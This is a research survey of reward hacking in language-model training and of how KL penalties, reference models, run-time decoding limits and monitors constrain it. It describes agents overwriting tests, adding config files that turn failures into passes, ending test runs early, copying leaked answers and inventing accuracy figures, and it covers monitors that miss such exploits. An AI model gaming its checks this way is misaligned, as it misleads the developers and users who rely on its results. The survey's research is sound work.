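Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model on example answers, which often come from a stronger model. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 Countdown answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, though nobody had asked it to, and roughly 190 of the answers they kept (about 1.2%) were cheats.

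When eight Qwen and Llama models went through reinforcement learning without these examples, only two learned to exploit the task. After supervised training on the examples, several of the others did too, starting with an exploit rate near zero and beginning to exploit within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% during training, and Qwen2.5-7B exploited in 96% of answers in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and the researchers could not establish why. Qwen3-8B's result seems to conflict with EleutherAI's finding that Qwen 3 models are slow to pick up exploits, but the same few exploits work on every Countdown puzzle, whereas EleutherAI's problems had 26 types of flaw.

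Khalifa and colleagues then tested whether the share of cheats mattered, using 2,000 examples of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Three small models began exploiting later when the share was 5%. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, still reached an exploit rate of about 80% at every share. Qwen2.5-3B ended at an exploit rate of about 19% with the 5% share and around 50% with the larger shares.

The examples also affected which exploit the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained on o4-mini's cheats, nearly always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to exploit from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target.

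Keeping only example answers that pass is common practice, but it can make a reference worse. On the Countdown puzzles, it removed few answers because o4-mini passed almost every time. It could matter much more on hard problems. If a stronger model solves a problem honestly in 2% of runs and cheats in 1%, a third of its passing answers are cheats. A model that copies those answers faithfully can then cheat every time at a KL divergence of only 1.1 nats, compared with 4.6 for the stronger model itself. Filtering changes the example answers in the same way that a very small $\beta$ changes the optimal policy, but the KL penalty doesn't count this change because it is measured from the model trained on the filtered answers.

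When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the examples, Qwen2.5-7B's exploit rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. The model also solved about 78% of puzzles without cheating, more than with any other remedy they tried. Removing the cheats requires an exact check of every example answer, but only once. They list no KL coefficient among their hyperparameters, so the clean examples may have helped only by keeping the model from sampling the exploit.

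With a KL penalty, a clean reference would also lower the minimum $\beta$ needed to keep cheating less common than failure, though not by much. If the model cannot solve a puzzle and passing earns a reward of 1, cutting the reference's cheating rate about a thousandfold, from 1.2% to 0.001%, lowers that minimum from about 0.23 to 0.09.

### What people write about AI

Human writing also includes stories, news and research about machines that misbehave. A prompt that tells a model it is an AI assistant may lead it to predict what an AI would do, which may differ from what a programmer would do. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training on such writing can change how often a model exploits its tasks.

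They generated one set of documents about a fictional world where Claude always exploits its reward and another about a world where it never does. The documents discussed exploits without showing any. In the largest model they tested, the first set raised the exploit rate on a range of office-style tasks from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. Many of these exploits were mild, such as exaggerating in a product review. Two of the smaller models did not respond as expected to one of the sets.

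Test tampering was much rarer. The team gave models simple Python problems and the code that would grade them, which had a flaw and comments pointing it out. After brief reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, a version of Claude Haiku tried to overwrite the test in 0.02% of cases without the documents, 0.09% with documents saying Claude always exploits, and 0.01% with documents saying it never does. The rates without those comments in the code were presumably lower.

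The documents may affect whether reinforcement learning finds an exploit more than how strongly a KL penalty discourages it. Raising the rate of attempts from 0.02% to 0.09% reduces the minimum divergence for always trying the exploit by only 1.5 nats. But only the model trained on documents saying Claude always exploits succeeded in overwriting the test, in 0.03% of cases. At 256 answers per step, reinforcement learning starting from that model would have a success to reinforce about every 13 steps, while starting from either of the other two it might have none for a long time.

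Fuller assistant training brought test overwriting back to zero, or to a rate indistinguishable from zero. Hu and colleagues also found signs that this training can hide an effect without removing it. They took models that no longer reasoned much about reward and trained them on tasks that rewarded exploits. All of the models learned to exploit more, but those that had earlier been trained on text saying that Claude always exploits reasoned about maximising reward far more often.

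In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They tested the models on thousands of questions that describe a situation and offer an AI two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out 9% of the data to remove most text about AI lowered this rate to 31%. Keeping that text and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, as 1% of the data, lowered it to 9%.

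These are large effects, but they look smaller in nats:

| Change to the training data | Behaviour | Rate before and after | Minimum nats to do it every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents saying Claude always exploits | Trying to overwrite the test | 0.02% to 0.09% | 8.5 to 7.0 |
| Documents saying Claude never exploits | Trying to overwrite the test | 0.02% to 0.01% | 8.5 to 9.2 |
| Less text about AI | Choosing the misaligned action | 45% to 31% | 0.8 to 1.2 |
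| More text about well-behaved AI | Choosing the misaligned action | 45% to 9% | 0.8 to 2.4 |

Tice and colleagues found that the benefit lasted through supervised and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training data included documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. Oddly, a model trained with extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the model trained on ordinary text after the same supervised and preference training.

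Choosing between two written options is very different from repairing code with tools. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) followed up this work with agents in mind. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), scores rose in situations close to the documents, but the gains disappeared in more realistic settings or after further training in reasoning.

Jose and Stastny's experiment suggests that developers cannot judge a reference model by its answers to questions about cheating. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, hoping this would keep the model from associating test exploits with bad behaviour in general. After training, the model described exploits favourably, even under hostile questioning.

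In reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests, nearly every run of this model learned to exploit the tests within 10 to 15 steps, sooner and more reliably than without the documents. The model also became more misaligned on other tasks than the ordinary model did. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the runs of the ordinary model that learned to exploit. A prompt saying that exploits were acceptable in this case did prevent the wider misbehaviour in the ordinary model. The documents had a much more predictable effect on what the model said about exploits than on what it learned from using them.

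### Training a character against cheating

Developers can also teach a model an explicit character, usually from a written constitution of rules and values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, do part of this by training a model on synthetic documents about its intended character before training it on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. A model taught a firm rule against gaming tests seems a much better reference than one trained only on a lot of code.

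*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested how well such a character persists when training rewards behavior that conflicts with it. The researchers trained the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on constitutions whose rules included being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They trained it first on about 13,000 documents describing the rules, then on answers that followed them, and finally with reinforcement learning in which another model rewarded it for following the constitution.

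The training reduced exploits in simple writing tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful". It did not reduce them on a set of software repairs where the tests contradict the task, so passing requires an exploit. Before any training that rewarded exploits, the model with the new character exploited these tests about as often as the original model. If a developer used it as the reference for a coding agent, an exploit on tasks like these would require about as many nats of KL divergence as it would with the original model as the reference.

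The researchers next trained both models as agents, over many tool calls, in coding environments that rewarded exploits. On a separate set of impossible programming problems, the original GPT-OSS's exploit rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the new character also learned to exploit. Adding more constitution training, as about a quarter of each step, did not lower their exploit rates, perhaps because it used single questions rather than long coding tasks. On the writing tasks, the models with the new character still exploited about half as often as the original model after the same training.

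The original model's change from 3% to 38% requires only 0.7 nats of KL divergence. A cap of 1 nat per run, far tighter than any developers use, would have allowed it.

The character did affect how the models reasoned. In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The models with the new character learned to answer more slowly than the original model but ended up answering nearly as often. They reasoned that the rules did not apply in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. One such reason was that a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". After the models were trained on exploits, language models acting as monitors also caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' exploits on the software repairs, apparently because these models exploited tasks where cheating is harder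 to spot.

A penalty toward such a reference might encourage this kind of reasoning. The reference normally discusses the rules, so an agent could keep that habit and change only the conclusion, with little extra divergence. Khursheed and colleagues did not compare penalty strengths, so this is a guess about the penalty's effect, worth checking before anyone relies on a character-trained reference.

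### Which references researchers have tested

Most of these experiments changed the model that training starts from, which is not quite a test of the reference. The starting model determines which exploits training is likely to find, while the reference determines how heavily the KL term penalizes them, and only when $\beta$ is above zero. The two are usually the same model, so their effects are easy to confuse.

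| Possible reference | What it contributes | Tests with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Rarely exploits tests unprompted, but has read about cheating and about AI that cheats | Ziegler and colleagues, on stories and summaries; none on exploitable coding tasks |
| Supervised assistant | Depends on its example answers, including any cheats among them | Golechha and colleagues, with Olmo and $\beta$ up to 0.1 |
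| Model trained on documents about exploits | Knows more exploits, seldom uses them unprompted | None; Golechha and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0 |
| Character-trained model | Fewer exploits in simple writing tasks, about as many in software repairs | No comparison of penalty strengths |
| Model that has been through reinforcement learning | May already favour exploits that earlier rewards reinforced | Golechha and colleagues, with GPT-OSS and $\beta$ up to 0.02 |

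A pretrained model has the lowest exploit rate in the table, but it would be an awkward reference for an agent because it does not reliably follow instructions or format tool calls correctly. Training would have to move the policy far from the reference just to teach it these skills. Developers would need a $\beta$ low enough for the reward to outweigh the KL penalty for that divergence, and the reward for a common exploit would then probably outweigh its penalty too.

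When they varied $\beta$, Golechha and colleagues used supervised versions of Olmo, from before its preference training and reinforcement learning. The prompt described the flaws, so the relevant rate was how often the model exploits a flaw it has been told about. These runs therefore give little evidence about a supervised reference in an environment that gives no hints.

References that have already been through reinforcement learning are common, and they are the most worrying. Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two released models of this kind, Kimi K2.5 and the largest GPT-OSS, on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks. Both reliably learned to exploit them, and also exploited tasks with a different structure. If a later training run used either of the resulting models as its reference, exploits would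 therefore be common from the start, including on tasks the earlier run never covered.

Khalifa and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, after its training on Countdown, on ordinary programming problems with a few visible tests. Among the solutions that passed those tests, 38% were cheats, compared with 3% for the original model. When $\beta$ is small, the best policy's solutions are distributed like the reference's passing solutions. These results therefore suggest that a policy with the Countdown-trained model as its reference would cheat on such problems roughly 38% of the time, without learning anything new about cheating.

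No one appears to have trained agents from the same starting model with different references. That experiment would show whether a reference that cheats less helps through the KL penalty or only because an agent that starts from it produces fewer cheats for training to reinforce. One version could start from a Countdown model trained on o4-mini's cheats and penalise it for diverging from a model not trained on them.

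Developers would also have to establish how rarely the reference model exploits. If they watch 3,000 runs and see no exploit, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. At that rate, a policy that always exploits must have a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats from the reference. To raise that minimum to 13.8 nats with the same confidence, they would need about three million runs without an exploit. The runs would also have to include the neglected repositories, misleading comments and failing tests that can prompt an exploit, about as often as the agent will encounter them in training.

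## What remains of the constraint when the agent is deployed

Developers apply the KL penalty only during training. A deployed agent normally runs without the reference policy, so any protection from the penalty must come from the trained weights. Nothing then measures or limits how far the agent diverges from the reference on a customer's repository. Even an agent that stays close to the reference can exploit flaws in its task if the reference would do the same.

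### A low average and a new prompt

The KL divergence in a training log is an average over the training prompts. Suppose a coding agent behaves exactly like its reference on 99.9% of those prompts. The other 0.1% involve a broken test runner, and on these the agent always uses an exploit that the reference uses once in a million runs. Its trajectory KL, the total divergence over a run, is at least 13.8 nats on these prompts and zero on the rest, so the average can be as low as 0.0138 nats. If a company deploys the agent with the same weights on old repositories where 30% of tasks involve a broken test runner, it will use the exploit on 30% of its tasks. The average divergence there is at least 4.1 nats.

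A low average KL limits what the agent can do on the training prompts. Because KL is never negative, if the average is 0.5 nats, the prompts on which the agent always uses this exploit can make up at most 3.6% of the training prompts. This limit doesn't apply to kinds of prompt that were absent from training. If the agent gets a web browser only after training, the training log contains no information about how differently the agent and the reference policy would use it.

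Developers can run both models on new prompts and measure the divergence again, but a small sample can miss the problem. One of the multi-agent recipes checks its divergence on 170 examples. A random sample of 170 prompts has an 84% chance of including none that involve a broken test runner. A larger sample helps only if it resembles the agent's future work.

### When another agent's code suggests the exploit

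Code or plans from another agent, like a misleading comment in a repository, can make an exploit more likely under both the trained policy and the reference policy without increasing the KL divergence between them.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tested how exploits spread from one coding agent to another. The team first trained small open models on documents about three flaws in a Python testing setup, then trained them with reinforcement learning on hard competition problems. The reinforcement learning included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, but the models still learned to exploit the flaws. The team did not try other coefficients in this setting.

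The team then used two of these models as sources. One usually added a configuration file that makes the test program report failures as passes, and the other usually ended the test program before it could record a failure. The targets were other models, which the team did not retrain. Each target received up to ten of a source's passing programs, presented as examples from a teammate, and then wrote a program for a different problem. In a separate experiment, a source wrote a plan for the target to carry out and could revise the plan when the program failed.

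The team counted a program as an exploit only if it contained one of the three known tricks, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter check. The table gives the percentage of programs that were exploits after ten examples, and the percentage of problems on which the target produced at least one exploit while following a plan.

| Target model | Examples with the configuration file | Examples that end the tests early | Plans from the configuration-file source |
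|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7 | 19.1 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 15.6 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 40.9 |

Exploits almost disappeared when the examples came from sources whose training left out either the documents or the reinforcement learning. No target's exploit rate exceeded 2.1%, and none exceeded 1% when the plans came from an ordinary model.

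A model's KL divergence from itself is zero in every context, so if a developer used Claude Opus 4.7 as the reference for further training, a policy identical to it would incur no KL penalty and would still exploit 85% of these tasks after seeing the examples. If the reference exploited only one task in a thousand without examples, a policy that exploited 85% without examples would have a KL divergence of at least 5.4 nats from the reference.

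Some targets may not have intended to cheat. The prompt presented the examples as solutions that had passed the team's grader, and the configuration files look like reusable testing code. Hu and colleagues suggest that this resemblance helps explain why targets copied the configuration file more often than the early exit. The KL penalty is the same whether or not the agent intends to cheat.

Low exploit rates on a first attempt can also be misleading. When the target's first program failed, the team returned the error messages and allowed up to eight rounds of revision. GPT-5.5, which had almost never copied the configuration file, then produced an exploit on 25% of the tasks it had initially failed.

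Exploits could also persist after the original source had left. The team built chains in which each agent learned from the previous agent's passing programs, and analysed when exploits would spread. Let $x$ be the share of exploits among the passing programs, and suppose it is small. An agent that sees $k$ examples has a chance of about $kx$ of seeing an exploit. If it copies a single exploit with probability $\theta$ and otherwise passes honestly with probability $u$, the share among its own passing programs is about

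$$x_{\text{next}} \approx \frac{k\,\theta}{u}\,x .$$

With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the share of exploits doubles at each step if agents solve 25% of tasks honestly and falls by more than a third if they solve 80%. This is consistent with the experiments, where honest solutions generally diluted the exploits on the full set of tasks, but exploits persisted or spread in several chains on hard tasks.

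In one hard-task chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the comments justifying the early exit became more frequent and more persuasive from one agent to the next. Qwen3-235B exploited 87% of tasks after seeing ten examples from the sixth agent, compared with 16% after examples from the original source. None of the Gemini agents' weights changed, so the measured KL between each agent and its original version would have stayed at zero.

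### How often released agents exploit their tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured exploits by 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks that take many tool calls. The agents had a command shell and Python, and worked on data pipelines, server logs, slow programs and damaged datasets. Each task had an honest solution, but the agents could also reach grading scripts and data about the task, as they can in many public tests of coding agents.

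In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions did not mention, and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and found that it never loaded the machine-learning model the task required. The agent submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The true rates for the two Claude models could be as high as 1.3%. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1-Zero but mostly supervised post-training, exploited 0.6% of the time. R1-Zero's rate was much higher than V3's in all four task families. This suggests that reinforcement learning increased exploits, although the two models' post-training also differed in other ways.

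R1-Zero's training did include a KL penalty. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the coefficient was 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so there were 26 such periods. Under the idealised formula for repeated resets, the penalty was equivalent to one toward the original model with a coefficient of about 0.00004. Moreover, if the original reference had exploited as rarely as V3, raising the exploit rate to 13.9% would have required only 0.31 nats of KL divergence. The comparison therefore gives no information about the effect of a substantial penalty.

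Thaman also joined tasks into chains of up to seven steps, where each step needed the previous step's output. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, increased moderately up to four, rose sharply at five and then levelled off. The fifth step is the first graded on data the agent cannot see, so the jump probably comes more from the structure of the tasks than from the length of the chain. Longer chains also give the agent more chances to use an exploit, which would raise the rate per chain even if the rate per step stayed constant.

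Task difficulty had a clearer effect. Every model's exploit rate was higher on harder versions of the same tasks, which offered the same opportunities to exploit them. The rate rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0.6% to 3.9% for V3 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, although the increases for the models that started at zero are too small to be reliable individually. Successful honest runs typically took 23 tool calls on the harder versions and 12 on the standard ones. An evaluation on easy tasks can therefore underestimate how often a deployed agent will exploit difficult ones.

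Thaman changed the environment by protecting the grading files, hiding unnecessary data, randomising intermediate outputs and checking individual steps. Together these measures reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). Protecting the grader and its files was the most effective single measure, but on its own it reduced the exploit rate only to 3.8%.

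Newer models still look for shortcuts. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested eight models, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, on 20 difficult tasks from the large software projects Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. Each task corresponded to a change that the project's programmers had already made, so an agent could try to find their solution instead of working out its own. Every model attempted each task three times in a sandbox with no network access and no later versions of the code.

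Nearly every model searched for the existing solution at least once, and models did so on all but two tasks. Agents usually began honestly and started searching when they got stuck. Some searched the project's Git history for later changes, then Git's raw storage, and finally the whole disk. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project in a way that leaves the solution behind, and looked for leftover changes before settling on its own plan.

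The sandbox contained no solution to find, so Gui could record only attempts, not successful exploits. The results list the kinds of search on each task but give no rate per run. Some searches may have been legitimate. Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, met the criteria only by inspecting installed packages on a task about fixing a build system, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui attributes the searches to earlier training in environments that leaked solutions, but did not train any models to test this.

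The two studies show that exploits, or attempts at them, still occur after current training. Neither study varied the KL penalty, so they don't show that KL regularization failed to prevent them.

### Consulting the reference at run time

Developers could run the reference policy alongside the deployed agent and limit each token the agent writes. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, use this approach to stop a language model from reproducing copyrighted books. Their reference is a smaller model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the method finds the distribution closest to the large model's that stays within a KL allowance of the reference's. The solution is a weighted geometric mean,

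$$p^*(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,w}\;p_{\text{large}}(y)^{\,1-w},$$

where a tighter allowance requires a larger weight $w$. Unused allowance carries over to later tokens, up to a fixed total $K$. By the chain rule, the KL divergence of the whole output from the reference is at most $K$ for every prompt, including prompts that nobody tested. The same argument covers an agent's run with tool results, provided that the total does not start afresh at each tool call.

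A run-time limit therefore solves the problem of new prompts but not that of shared context. If the reference policy would also copy a teammate's exploit, the agent can copy it however small the allowance.

He et al. tested the method on copying and general writing, not on agents that use tools. With a 1.8-billion-parameter reference and a 70-billion-parameter model, the method removed at least 75% of the excess copying, and 53% of the factual claims in generated biographies were accurate, compared with 9% for the reference alone. Generation took about 1.1 times as long, while a method that ran the 70-billion-parameter model twice per token took twice as long. The delay would be greater for an agent because its usual reference is as large as the agent itself.

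Exploits are harder to block this way than copying, because an exploit may need only a few unusual tokens, while reproducing a long passage requires divergence at many. The smallest allowance in the experiments was 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens, or 20 nats in total. That is more than the 13.8 nats an agent needs to always use an exploit that the reference policy uses one time in a million.

Carrying unused allowance forward makes this worse. Copying tends to begin early in an output, so the method can withhold some allowance at the start. The agents in Gui's experiments usually turned to shortcuts after an honest attempt stalled, when they could have saved a large allowance. A fixed cap of 0.1 nats at every token would limit a one-in-a-million token to a probability of about 1.2% each time. But it would do little against an exploit made of fairly ordinary tokens, and it balanced copying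 and quality less well in the book experiments.

The researchers also tried limiting the largest probability ratio instead of the average log-ratio. Under a limit of $K$ nats, nothing can become more than $e^K$ times as likely as under the reference. With $K = 1$ for a whole run, a one-in-a-million exploit could occur in at most 2.7 of every million runs, compared with up to 95,000 under a KL limit of 1 nat. However, a task the reference solves 1% of the time could be solved at most 2.7% of the time, which would undo much of the benefit of training.

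Other decoding methods use a reward to steer the model's choice of tokens. For these, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proves that the divergence from the original model is at most an amount proportional to the length of the output.

A less intrusive option is to leave the agent's choices alone and raise an alarm when its actions are much less likely under the reference than under the agent. On runs produced by the reference, the ratio of the agent's probability to the reference's averages at most 1, so an alarm set at 1,000 would go off falsely in at most one run in 1,000. But the alarm has to monitor the agent's runs, where useful actions can also raise the ratio because training has deliberately made many of them more likely.

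Suppose the agent has learned to always use a debugging command where the reference would use it once in 10,000 times. The log-ratio for that command is 9.2 nats. In a repository where a misleading comment leads the reference to tamper with the tests 5% of the time, an agent that always tampers has a log-ratio of only 3.0 nats. Any threshold low enough to catch the tampering would also flag the debugging command. Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long run. At 1% per tool call, 63% of honest runs with 100 calls would trigger at least one alarm, and at 0.1% about 10% would.

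A second model used to judge the agent's work also makes errors. Hu and colleagues found that verifier models blocked most exploits but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of the verifiers let more exploits through when told that a program had passed the flawed tests. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model judged a small sample of agent runs using the task description, the transcript and the result. It missed 65% of the exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs.

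*BenchShield* attributes these errors to missing evidence. A transcript shows what an agent attempted, but determining whether the attempt affected the reward may require the grader's source code and records from the machine. A reference policy that scores only the transcript would also lack this evidence.
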